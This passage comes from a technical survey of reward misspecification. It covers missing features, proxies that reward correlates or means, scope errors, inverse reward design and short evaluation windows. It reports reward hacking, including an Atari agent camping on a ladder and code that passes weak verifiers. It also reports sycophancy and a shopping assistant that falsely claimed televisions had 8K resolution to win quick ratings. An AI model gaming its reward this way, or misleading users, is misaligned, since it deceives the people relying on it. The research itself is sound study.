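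They tested the method on four tasks (COVID, glucose, traffic and a small grid world), with three training runs for each. In COVID, after two updates, the repaired reward produced substantially better policies than any of the five alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch. Its results were also more stable, and training on it for longer did not make the policy worse. No alternative beat the repaired reward on any of the four tasks after the first round of preferences, though its lead in traffic was not statistically significant.

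One of the alternatives also learned an additive correction but did not compare its runs with the reference policy's, and it did worse even with many preferences. A model that can represent a missing feature still needs data from which to learn it, and comparing two runs with equally unpopular lockdowns provides little information about political cost.

A simulated judge supplied the preferences in these tests. It compared whole runs of 192 decisions using the true reward, with some random error, so it already took political cost into account. Human judges can correct an omission only if they notice it, and they may not see public anger in a record of infections and restrictions.

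## Rewarding a correlate or a means instead of the goal

The other kind of ontological error is substituting one feature for another, as when average speed replaced commute time in the traffic simulator. The harm depends on how the rewarded feature is related to the goal.

### Four relations to the goal

Suppose the goal is for children to read well. Many things go together with reading ability, but for different reasons.

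| Feature | Relation to the goal | Causal graph | Effect of raising the feature directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding stories | Constituent | No arrow, because it is part of reading well | Reading improves, unless another part of it gets worse |
| Hours of practice | Cause (means) | Practice → reading | Reading improves for as long as practice helps |
| Score on a reading test | Effect (symptom) | Reading → score | Reading stays the same |
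| Shoe size | Correlate through a common cause | Shoe size ← age → reading | Reading stays the same |

In a causal diagram, an arrow points from a cause to its effect. When an agent sets a feature directly, it overrides the arrows pointing into that feature but leaves the arrows pointing out of it intact. More practice can improve reading because an arrow leads from practice to reading. No arrow leads to reading from test scores or shoe size, so giving children the answers raises their scores without improving their reading, and buying them bigger shoes changes neither their age nor their reading.

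A feature can relate to the goal in more than one of these ways. A test score is mainly a symptom, but it is also a means if a good score encourages a child to read more.

### Why correlates invite causal Goodhart

Symptoms and common-cause correlates both accompany the goal without being part of it or bringing it about. The argument against rewarding them, and for rewarding constituents, has four steps:

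1. Training favours policies that raise the rewarded feature, however they do it.
2. A correlate is not part of the goal, so it can in principle rise while the goal stays where it is.
3. If the agent can find a way to do this, and it earns more than working through the goal, training will favour it. The result is causal Goodhart.
4. A constituent cannot rise without the goal, because raising it already achieves part of the goal.

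The third step depends on the situation. If a school guards its tests well, teaching children to read may be the easiest way to raise their scores, and the scores are then a good reward. A more capable agent is likely to find more ways to earn the reward without achieving the goal, so a symptom that is safe to reward now may not be safe to reward as agents improve.

Language models provide a current example. Developers often reward a model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Passing is a symptom of correctness, but a faulty program can also pass if the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case on the assumption that every correct answer passes. If the check accepts a share $p$ of all answers, and a share $q$ of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of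 correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%. The reward has gone up, but correct answers have fallen from 45% to 42%. In their model of training, such a reversal occurs exactly when, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p ,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from the higher acceptance rate.

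Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record, however complete, because the check gives the same results whether or not the answers it accepts are right. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell. A correction based on auditing some of the answers reversed the trend.

### Two hard cases

The fourth step of the argument holds only if nothing else changes. Neth gives an example in which the value of a world is the sum of its happiness $x$ and its beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Happiness is part of the goal by definition. But if a system starts at $x=y=3$ and maximises happiness alone, it ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y=0$, and the total falls from 6 to 4.25. The harm comes from leaving beauty out of the proxy, not from a broken causal link. From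 a poorer start at $x=y=2$, the same proxy would have raised the total from 4 to 4.25.

A shared budget also makes correlates more dangerous. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, that optimising a proxy drives down the attributes it omits, still applies when the proxy consists only of a correlate. If happiness were all that mattered and the system maximised beauty, happiness would fall to zero. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimisation.

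Average speed as a proxy for commute time is harder to classify. For one car on a fixed route, travel time is distance divided by average speed, so each determines the other. That no longer holds when the proxy averages speed over several cars. In the earlier toy example, stopping two cars on the ramp saved each of the 18 highway drivers about 9 seconds, which is part of what the planner wanted, but after a ten-minute wait each ramp driver had lost about 9 minutes.

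This failure is therefore more like happiness crowding out beauty than like cheating on a test. A designer who asked only whether faster driving is part of a shorter commute would have approved the proxy. The designer also needs to ask whether the proxy combines different drivers' gains and losses in the same way the goal does.

### When a proxy rewards the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a means can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though the means does lead to the goal. In the paper's introductory example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she prefers ice cream but wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

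They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step instead of its discounted return. Let $r^*$ be the highest possible average. The optimal value of a state is

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(S_t)-r^*\big)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\right],$$

where the agent follows the best policy. This is how much more than the average the agent can expect to collect in total by starting in $s$. A state can have a high value and a low reward if it leads somewhere good.

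A proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, for some $c>0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (but not 0),

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_* .$$

The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for harmless rescaling and shifting of the proxy. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, measures how far the proxy has moved from the reward towards the value.

Their example has three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*:

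- In the **common state**, the reward is 0. Moving takes the agent to the means with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- At the **means**, the reward is −1. Moving always leads to the goal, and staying keeps the agent at the means.
- At the **goal**, the reward is a large number $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

With $M=20$ and $\varepsilon=1/100$, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, plus one at the means and one at the goal. Its total reward over these 102 steps is 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 1 at the means instead of −1.

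| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | 1 | −1 |

The agent that maximises the proxy stays at the means, and no policy has a lower true average than −1.

Very little conflation is enough to cause this. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the means has a value of 18.6 and the goal 19.8, which are close because the goal is only one step from the means. The proxy's degree of conflation in the table is about 0.10, and any degree above about 0.06 would lead to the same policy.

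Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every proxy with at least that degree makes the agent stay at the means. Any degree of conflation is therefore disastrous in some environment, though in any given environment a small enough degree is harmless. With $\varepsilon=1/100$, raising $M$ would lower the degree at which conflation becomes disastrous from 0.06 towards 0.01, but never below 0.01.

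As with the driving agent, the failure is a switch of corners. The agent can be at the goal for at most about one step in 102, so the policies' long-run averages form a very flat triangle, and a slight tilt in the reward is enough to move the best policy to a different corner.

The example depends on an environment where high-reward states are hard to revisit and a state with high value but low reward is easy to stay in or return to. Marklund and colleagues imagine such an environment for an AI therapist treating obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A reward function learned from professional transcripts might give reward for each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist could get more by repeating the short exercises indefinitely.

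They also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to fit real rewards exactly. The harm comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state. The same value function is harmless when used as a potential, because a potential rewards the agent only for changes in value.

### How comparisons turn value into reward

Developers may reward a means without intending to. The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour only by the reward within it. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also add the value of the state in which the clip leaves the agent. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state, one leading to $u$ and the other to $v$.

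1. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so people's preference depends only on $V_*(u)-V_*(v)$.
2. The learning method attributes the preference to reward, and sets $\hat r(u)-\hat r(v)=V_*(u)-V_*(v)$.
3. If chains of such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

With unlimited data, the method recovers value instead of reward, which is conflation of degree 1. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon=1/100$, the agent stays at the means whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01. The goal is worth reaching only if $M$ exceeds 1, so the method fails in nearly every case where it is. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

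*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) had already proposed a remedy: learning the reward and the value as two separate functions. The paper tested this method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same state, because the values then cancelled out.

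The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the test does not show how well the method would work with real people. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate ends from means perfectly.

### The ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents without the game score, using rewards learned from comparisons of clips lasting less than two seconds. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe the agent climbing to the top rung and staying there. Finishing the level ends the game, but the agent could collect the learned reward on the ladder indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

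*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) attributes the ladder case to a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. This seems to be a mistake, because Ibarz and colleagues list *Montezuma's Revenge* among the games they added to those Christiano and colleagues had used.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it. When they kept updating the reward during training, new comparisons could penalise an exploit soon after it appeared.

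It is not clear that human anticipation caused the ladder failure. In most of the experiments, a program judged the clips by their game score, so human anticipation played no part in those judgments. The runs with human judges are better evidence of its effect. The judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in the clip, yet they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

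### Spurious features in learned reward models

Developers train many language models on the scores of a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. A reward model can learn *spurious* features, which correlate with good answers in the training data but do not make them good. Length is the best-known example, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses it to illustrate causal Goodhart.

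*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. A model that ignored length would prefer the padded answer to the wrong one as often as it preferred the shorter correct answer to the wrong one. An older model usually chose the padded answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers had similar lengths. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes preferred the wrong answer to the padded correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

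All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

To correct such biases, Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the biases about length, expressed doubt and answer order, but worked less well for sycophancy and the preference for particular models' writing styles.

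Removing one correlate may also push the optimisation towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
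| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have shown the damage.

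### Separating causes from correlates

Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone cannot fully separate the causes of quality from its correlates, because of partial identifiability. Editing the answers can provide more information. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests for length bias by shortening an answer without changing its content and checking whether the score changes.

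Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use edited answers for training. Their method, Crome, starts from a causal graph in which an answer has causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. Crome then adds two kinds of training pairs:

- **Causal pairs.** A language model rewrites an answer to make one causal attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.
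- **Neutral pairs.** Two answers appear with an unrelated question, and the reward model learns to score them equally. Neither answers the question, so any remaining preference must rest on something spurious.

Crome doesn't require designers to list the spurious features in advance, which is useful when they don't know which ones a reward model has learned. But it uses a language model to choose which attributes count as causal, and that model's rewrites may change other things too. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

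*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, which made the model's scores much less sensitive to length and sycophancy. The comparison models tended to give lower scores to longer mathematical answers, as did several of the newer models in Fein and colleagues' tests.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that such a correction works. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. The same corrected reward can help one language model and harm another, depending on how each behaved before training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring both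 the quality of the new answers and changes in features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all of this. Srivastava and colleagues did part of it by having Crome pick the best of $N$ answers, and found consistent gains across values of $N$.

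## Scope errors: the right measure over too few states

A *scope error* occurs when a proxy measures the right thing over only some of the relevant places, times or states. The term covers two problems. In the first, the proxy gives no score outside some region, so a system can improve its score by moving harm there, even from the first day of training. In the second, the proxy scores every state, but its designers had only some of them in mind when they wrote and checked it. This error causes no harm until the system reaches the unchecked states, so the proxy looks correct everywhere the designers have looked.

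### Moving costs into an unmeasured region

Pan and colleagues illustrate scope errors with a city that monitors only its highways. Suppose congestion is 6 units on highways and 4 on local streets, and a traffic system can divert cars. Each unit it removes from the highways adds 2 to local streets.

| Units moved | Highway cost (the proxy) | Local cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
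| 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Moving 5 units cuts the measured cost from 6 to 1 and raises the true cost from 10 to 15. The highway figures are accurate. Better coordination between cars might remove 3 units from the highways without affecting local streets, which would lower the true cost to 7, but a system trained on this proxy would still get more reward for moving 5 units.

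The harm depends on how much each unit moved off the highway adds locally. If each added only half a unit, moving 5 would lower the true cost to 7.5. In a real city, the amount added per unit probably rises as the side streets fill up. Suppose moving $x$ units adds $0.2x^2$ locally. The true cost then falls to 8.75 at 2.5 units, returns to 10 at 5 units and reaches 11.2 when all 6 have moved. A trial that moved only a few units would therefore make the highway-only proxy look good. Pan and colleagues tested one scope proxy, which monitored speed only near the merge, and found that the true reward fell as models grew.

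The city can fix this without monitoring every street. At the original exchange rate, if it also monitored a random 60% of local streets, each diverted unit would save 1 on the highways but add an average of 1.2 on the monitored local streets, so the system would no longer gain by diverting traffic. This works only if the system can't learn which streets have monitors. Otherwise, it could send the cars down the unmonitored 40%.

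### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what happens when a robot enters states its designer never checked. In their example, an engineer designs a robot for dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, to which the reward assigns an arbitrary value because the engineer never considered it.

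The method of *inverse reward design* treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward and infers what the engineer could have meant, given the environment she had in mind.

1. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the written weights $\theta$. This gives expected feature totals $\tilde\phi$, such as the number of grass squares crossed.
2. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training. If the true weights are $\theta^*$, the probability of writing $\theta$ is
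$$P(\theta \mid \theta^*) \propto \exp(\beta\,\theta^*\cdot\tilde\phi),$$
where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible $\theta^*$.
4. It draws a sample of possible true weights and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

Suppose the engineer chooses between two rewards. In training, the first keeps the robot off the grass and the second takes it across two squares of grass. Let $\beta=1$, and let the true weight on grass be either −1 or +1, with equal probability. She would write the first reward 88% of the time if the weight is −1 and 12% of the time if it is +1, so seeing the first reward raises the probability of −1 from 50% to 88%. There is no lava in training, so her choice gives no information about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it does not change.

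The robot now chooses between a four-step route that crosses one square of lava and a six-step detour. Each step has a reward of −1, and the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10.

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The robot goes around the lava because it plans for the worst case. Uncertainty alone would not protect it, since a robot that maximised average reward would still cross.

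Worst-case planning also needs a sensible reference point, because the chosen route can depend on where each feature's zero is set. If we scored both routes relative to the lava route, the lava route would score 0 under every weight and the detour would score −12 in its worst case, so the robot would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average feature totals from training worked best.

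"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

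In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as a target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using this method to avoid everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers' mistakes are random rather than systematic.

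### Later methods for unchecked states

Two projects from 2018 gathered more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* had designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treated each reward as an observation of the same true reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues asked the designer to choose between candidate rewards. They selected the questions whose answers would be most informative, and their method substantially outperformed the original in test environments.

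The closest recent successor is the Max-Min method of Liu and colleagues, which also plans for the worst case. The method assumes a correlation between proxy and true reward, but this correlation does not constrain the true reward for states and actions that the base policy never visits. The worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low, just as the robot in Lavaland must allow for lava having a very low reward. Their guarantee of improvement over the base policy applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits.

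The method recognises unfamiliar states with a network that estimates how much more often the new policy visits a state than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO, the earlier method, still entered unvisited regions because this network was trained too little. More thorough training greatly reduced such visits. In the COVID and glucose tasks the network detected none, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones.

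With language models, a scope error may cause failure even if nothing outside the model changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. One response is to train several reward models and treat their scores cautiously where they may be wrong. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does this for models that score individual steps of reasoning. It estimates how reliable each reward model is for the reasoning so far, then shifts weight towards more conservative scores.

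An ensemble of reward models is probably not enough by itself. In Liu and colleagues' language-model task, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward and did worse than Max-Min in the worst case. Models trained on the same data can all give an unfamiliar answer the same wrong score, whereas inverse reward design starts from what the training environment could not have revealed.

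### Short windows and discounting

A measure can also cover too short a period. *Position* (2026) argues that effects on people's well-being appear late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on immediate signals such as engagement. Any harm that appears after measurement ends then has no effect on the reward.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects examples from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. In one, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and adverts. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5%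 after three weeks but up after three months.

The experts still thought such reversals were rare. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. This is good evidence about ordinary product changes, though a two-month comparison would miss any reversal that takes longer. Sigerson and colleagues also note that platforms stop experiments early when the results are obviously bad, and that there is little systematic public evidence. An optimiser that searches for whatever raises the early measure may also find reversals more often than engineers testing ordinary ideas.

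Discounting gives later outcomes gradually less weight instead of ignoring everything after a cutoff. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 in thirty days counts as only 0.42 today, so a system would accept it for an immediate gain of 1. With a factor of 0.99, the same loss counts as 7.4, and the system would refuse. A low factor is a scope error only if the designers care more about the future than it implies.

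Users usually rate chatbots at the end of a conversation, before they have acted on the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on two kinds of feedback. A simulated customer gave one kind straight after the conversation and the other after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with an assistant trained on one kind or the other, rate it from 1 to 5, find out whether the product met their requirements, and rate it again.

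| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. The utility score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, so customers of the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues explain that an assistant can raise an immediate rating by changing what a customer expects, without changing what the customer gets.

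OpenAI's first account of the flattering GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed timing. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Its later account put more emphasis on the balance between reward signals, so the incident can count as a scope error or a misweighting.

Short windows can also get the size of an effect wrong without reversing it. In a month-long experiment with 1,996 people, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI that sought a relationship with its users appealed strongly to them at first, but less over time. Over the whole month, people still rated it more likeable and engaging than an AI that avoided relationships, but early ratings overestimated their long-term approval.

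### Judging the long term by early signals

Designers who can't wait for a long-term outcome can try to predict it from several early signals, using a *surrogate index*. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared such predictions with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Policies chosen directly for their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

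An early signal that predicts the outcome well on average may still lead to bad treatment decisions. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews work on the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the signal but worsens the outcome, even though signal and outcome are positively associated. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that when the budget is limited, choosing whom to treat by an early signal can be worse than choosing at random, even if treatment moves the signal and the outcome in the same direction for everyone. Suppose a clinic can treat only one of two equally large groups. Treatment raises the signal by 2 in group A and 1 in group B, but it raises the outcome by 1 in A and 5 in B. Choosing by the signal means treating A, for a gain of 1 per patient, while a random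 choice would gain 3 on average.

Acting on the signal can also break its link to the outcome. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a platform finding in past experiments that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sending users a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 engagement for a reason unrelated to whether people will stay, which is causal Goodhart. The experts still preferred surrogates learned from long-running experiments to those learned from ordinary usage data, where early and later activity may be correlated simply because some people have more free time. They also found that the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the metric they care about, was often hard to improve on.

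### Missing features and changed worlds

One way to tell a scope error from an omitted feature is to check whether the existing measure, unchanged, would reveal the problem if applied to more places or for longer. Monitoring local streets would expose the diverted traffic, and asking Liang and colleagues' shoppers the same question later exposed the bad advice. Recording infections in more cities or over more years would not reveal the political cost missing from the COVID proxy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a harm that probably also reflects an omitted feature. Its participants talked with an AI every other day for three weeks and came to feel worse about dealing with other people, but they might go on rating the AI highly for years. The test depends on how the designers describe the measure, since they could also call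 local congestion a separate feature.

A proxy can also be right over its whole domain and fail later because the world has changed. The flat reward of 8 for a recommendation failed this way when viewers became more impatient. Sigerson and colleagues describe both problems in one setting. A week-long experiment misses people who don't visit that week, which a longer experiment would correct. It also misses people who join the platform next year, whom no experiment run today could include.

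*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the surrogate index. *Surrogacy* requires the early signals to capture a treatment's full effect on the outcome. *Comparability* requires the link between signals and outcome to be the same in the experiment as in the data used to learn it. If surrogacy fails, designers need another signal or a longer wait. If comparability fails because the world has changed, they need newer data.

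Inverse reward design helps with unfamiliar features, whether the designers overlooked them or they appeared later, but not when a familiar feature changes meaning. If rain turned the dirt paths into deep mud and the sensors still reported dirt, the robot would treat the mud as ordinary dirt and drive in, because its training environment contained plenty of dirt.

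## Does the line between wrong weights and wrong features depend on the choice of features?

Designers can describe local congestion as part of one overall measure or as a separate feature, so a proxy that ignores it may have either a scope error or an omitted feature. The other error types also depend on the description, because we can rewrite any weighted sum of features in terms of other features, which may change the type of error without changing the reward.

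### Rewriting a reward

Start with a reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ and an invertible matrix $A$. The new features $\phi' = A\phi$ are mixtures of the old ones. The reward stays the same if its weights become $\theta' = A^{-\mathsf T}\theta$, because

$$\theta'\cdot\phi' = \theta^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}A\,\phi = \theta\cdot\phi .$$

Suppose $f_1$ measures how freely traffic moves on highways, $f_2$ measures the same on local streets, and the true reward is $f_1+f_2$. A planner could instead record the total, $u=f_1+f_2$, and the difference, $v=f_1-f_2$.

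| Reward | In $f_1$ and $f_2$ | In $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | $f_1+f_2$ | $u$ |
| Proxy that undervalues local streets | $f_1+0.5f_2$ | $0.75u+0.25v$ |
| Proxy that ignores local streets | $f_1$ | $0.5u+0.5v$ |

The first proxy is misweighted in the original features, but in the new ones it contains $v$, which the true reward lacks, so the error looks ontological. The second proxy omits a feature in the original set and seems to include an irrelevant one in the new set.

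Changing the features can even swap the labels of two proxies. Suppose the true reward is $3f_1+f_2$. The proxy $f_1$ then omits $f_2$, and the proxy $f_1+f_2$ is misweighted. If the features are instead $u=f_1+f_2$ and $v=f_1-f_2$, the true reward is $2u+v$. The first proxy becomes $0.5u+0.5v$, which is misweighted, and the second becomes $u$, which omits $v$.

If a faulty proxy's weights are not a multiple of the true ones, its error can be a misweighting, an omission or a superfluous feature, depending on the choice of features. This is because an invertible linear change of features can turn any two linearly independent weight vectors into any other such pair.

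Rewriting a reward in terms of different features doesn't change the number it assigns to any state, so policies keep their values, a hackable pair of rewards stays hackable, and the STARC distance between rewards stays the same. A rule such as "wrong features do more harm than wrong weights" therefore can't hold for every choice of features, and anyone who proposes one has to say which features it applies to.

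### Zero weights and one feature per state

Labels can also change without any mixing if we add features to the list. The traffic proxy that replaces commute time with speed uses a wrong feature. But if the list includes both, speed has zero weight in the true reward and commute time has zero weight in the proxy, so only the weights differ.

In the extreme case, the list contains one feature for every state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then the rewards of the individual states, so every possible reward is a weighted sum of these features and every error is a misweighting. Such a list is of little use to designers, who would have to set a separate weight for every possible screen of Riverraid.

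A scope error is a special case of a zero weight. The measure can be split into two features, one that equals the measure inside a region and 0 elsewhere, and one that equals the measure on the rest of the map and 0 inside the region. The true reward gives both features the same weight, while the proxy gives the second a weight of zero.

Pan and colleagues classed the COVID proxy that ignores political cost as ontological. In Liu and colleagues' version, political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward. If the proxy gave it a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, the error would count as a misweighting, but the designers would hardly notice the difference, because a policy that loses 3.97 to political cost under the true reward would lose only 0.0004 under the proxy.

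Counting this one proxy as a misweighting rather than an ontological error changes the 2022 comparison. The share of misweightings for which the true reward fell goes from one of four to two of five, and the share of ontological errors goes from three of four to two of three.

A weight of exactly zero does matter in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the system reduces an omitted attribute to its minimum. But their model also restricts how we can describe the world, because it requires the true utility to increase with every attribute. That rules out $v$ in the traffic example, since the true reward there doesn't depend on $v$.

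### What reweighting can fix

The *span* of a set of features is the set of all rewards that we can make by weighting and adding them. A change of basis replaces $\phi$ with $A\phi$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. This leaves the span unchanged, so whether the true reward lies inside it does not depend on how we mix the features. If the span contains the true reward, or one that differs from it only by a harmless transformation, the designers can repair the proxy by changing its weights. Otherwise they need a new feature.

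Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot can measure whether the attic and bedroom are clean but not the kitchen. The true reward is $[1,1,1]$ and the proxy is $[1,0,0]$, and the STARC distance between them is 0.46. The best proxy the designers can get by reweighting is $[1,1,0]$, at a distance of 0.30 from the true reward. Better weights can remove part of the error, but the remaining 0.30 comes from the missing kitchen measurement. This division of the error is the same whichever two mixtures of the attic and bedroom readings the designers use as features.

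The line depends on which features are available, so two governments using the same proxy formula can need different repairs. A government that regularly surveys public anger can repair the COVID proxy by giving the survey a positive weight. Without such a measure, changing the weights probably won't repair it, because the political cost seems to come from strict rules at times when few people are visibly ill, and a weighted sum of separate terms for infections and restrictions cannot represent that combination.

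Outside a simulation, designers can't write down the true reward and check whether it lies in the span. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes an indirect test for robots that learn from people. If a person's guidance looks unlikely under every reward the robot can represent, the robot should conclude that it lacks a feature. For example, someone may steer the robot's arm to protect a fragile object when the robot has no feature for fragility.

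*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) presents an earlier version of this idea, in which the robot learns less from corrections it cannot explain. This greatly reduced unintended learning and did not impair learning from relevant corrections. But the method does not identify the missing feature, and a clumsy correction could look much like a meaningful one that the robot can't represent.

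### Algorithms that depend on the choice of features

Some methods for handling faulty rewards give different results when the features change. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider errors that may corrupt each feature's weight independently. If two sources disagree, the true reward might then take some weights from one source and some from the other.

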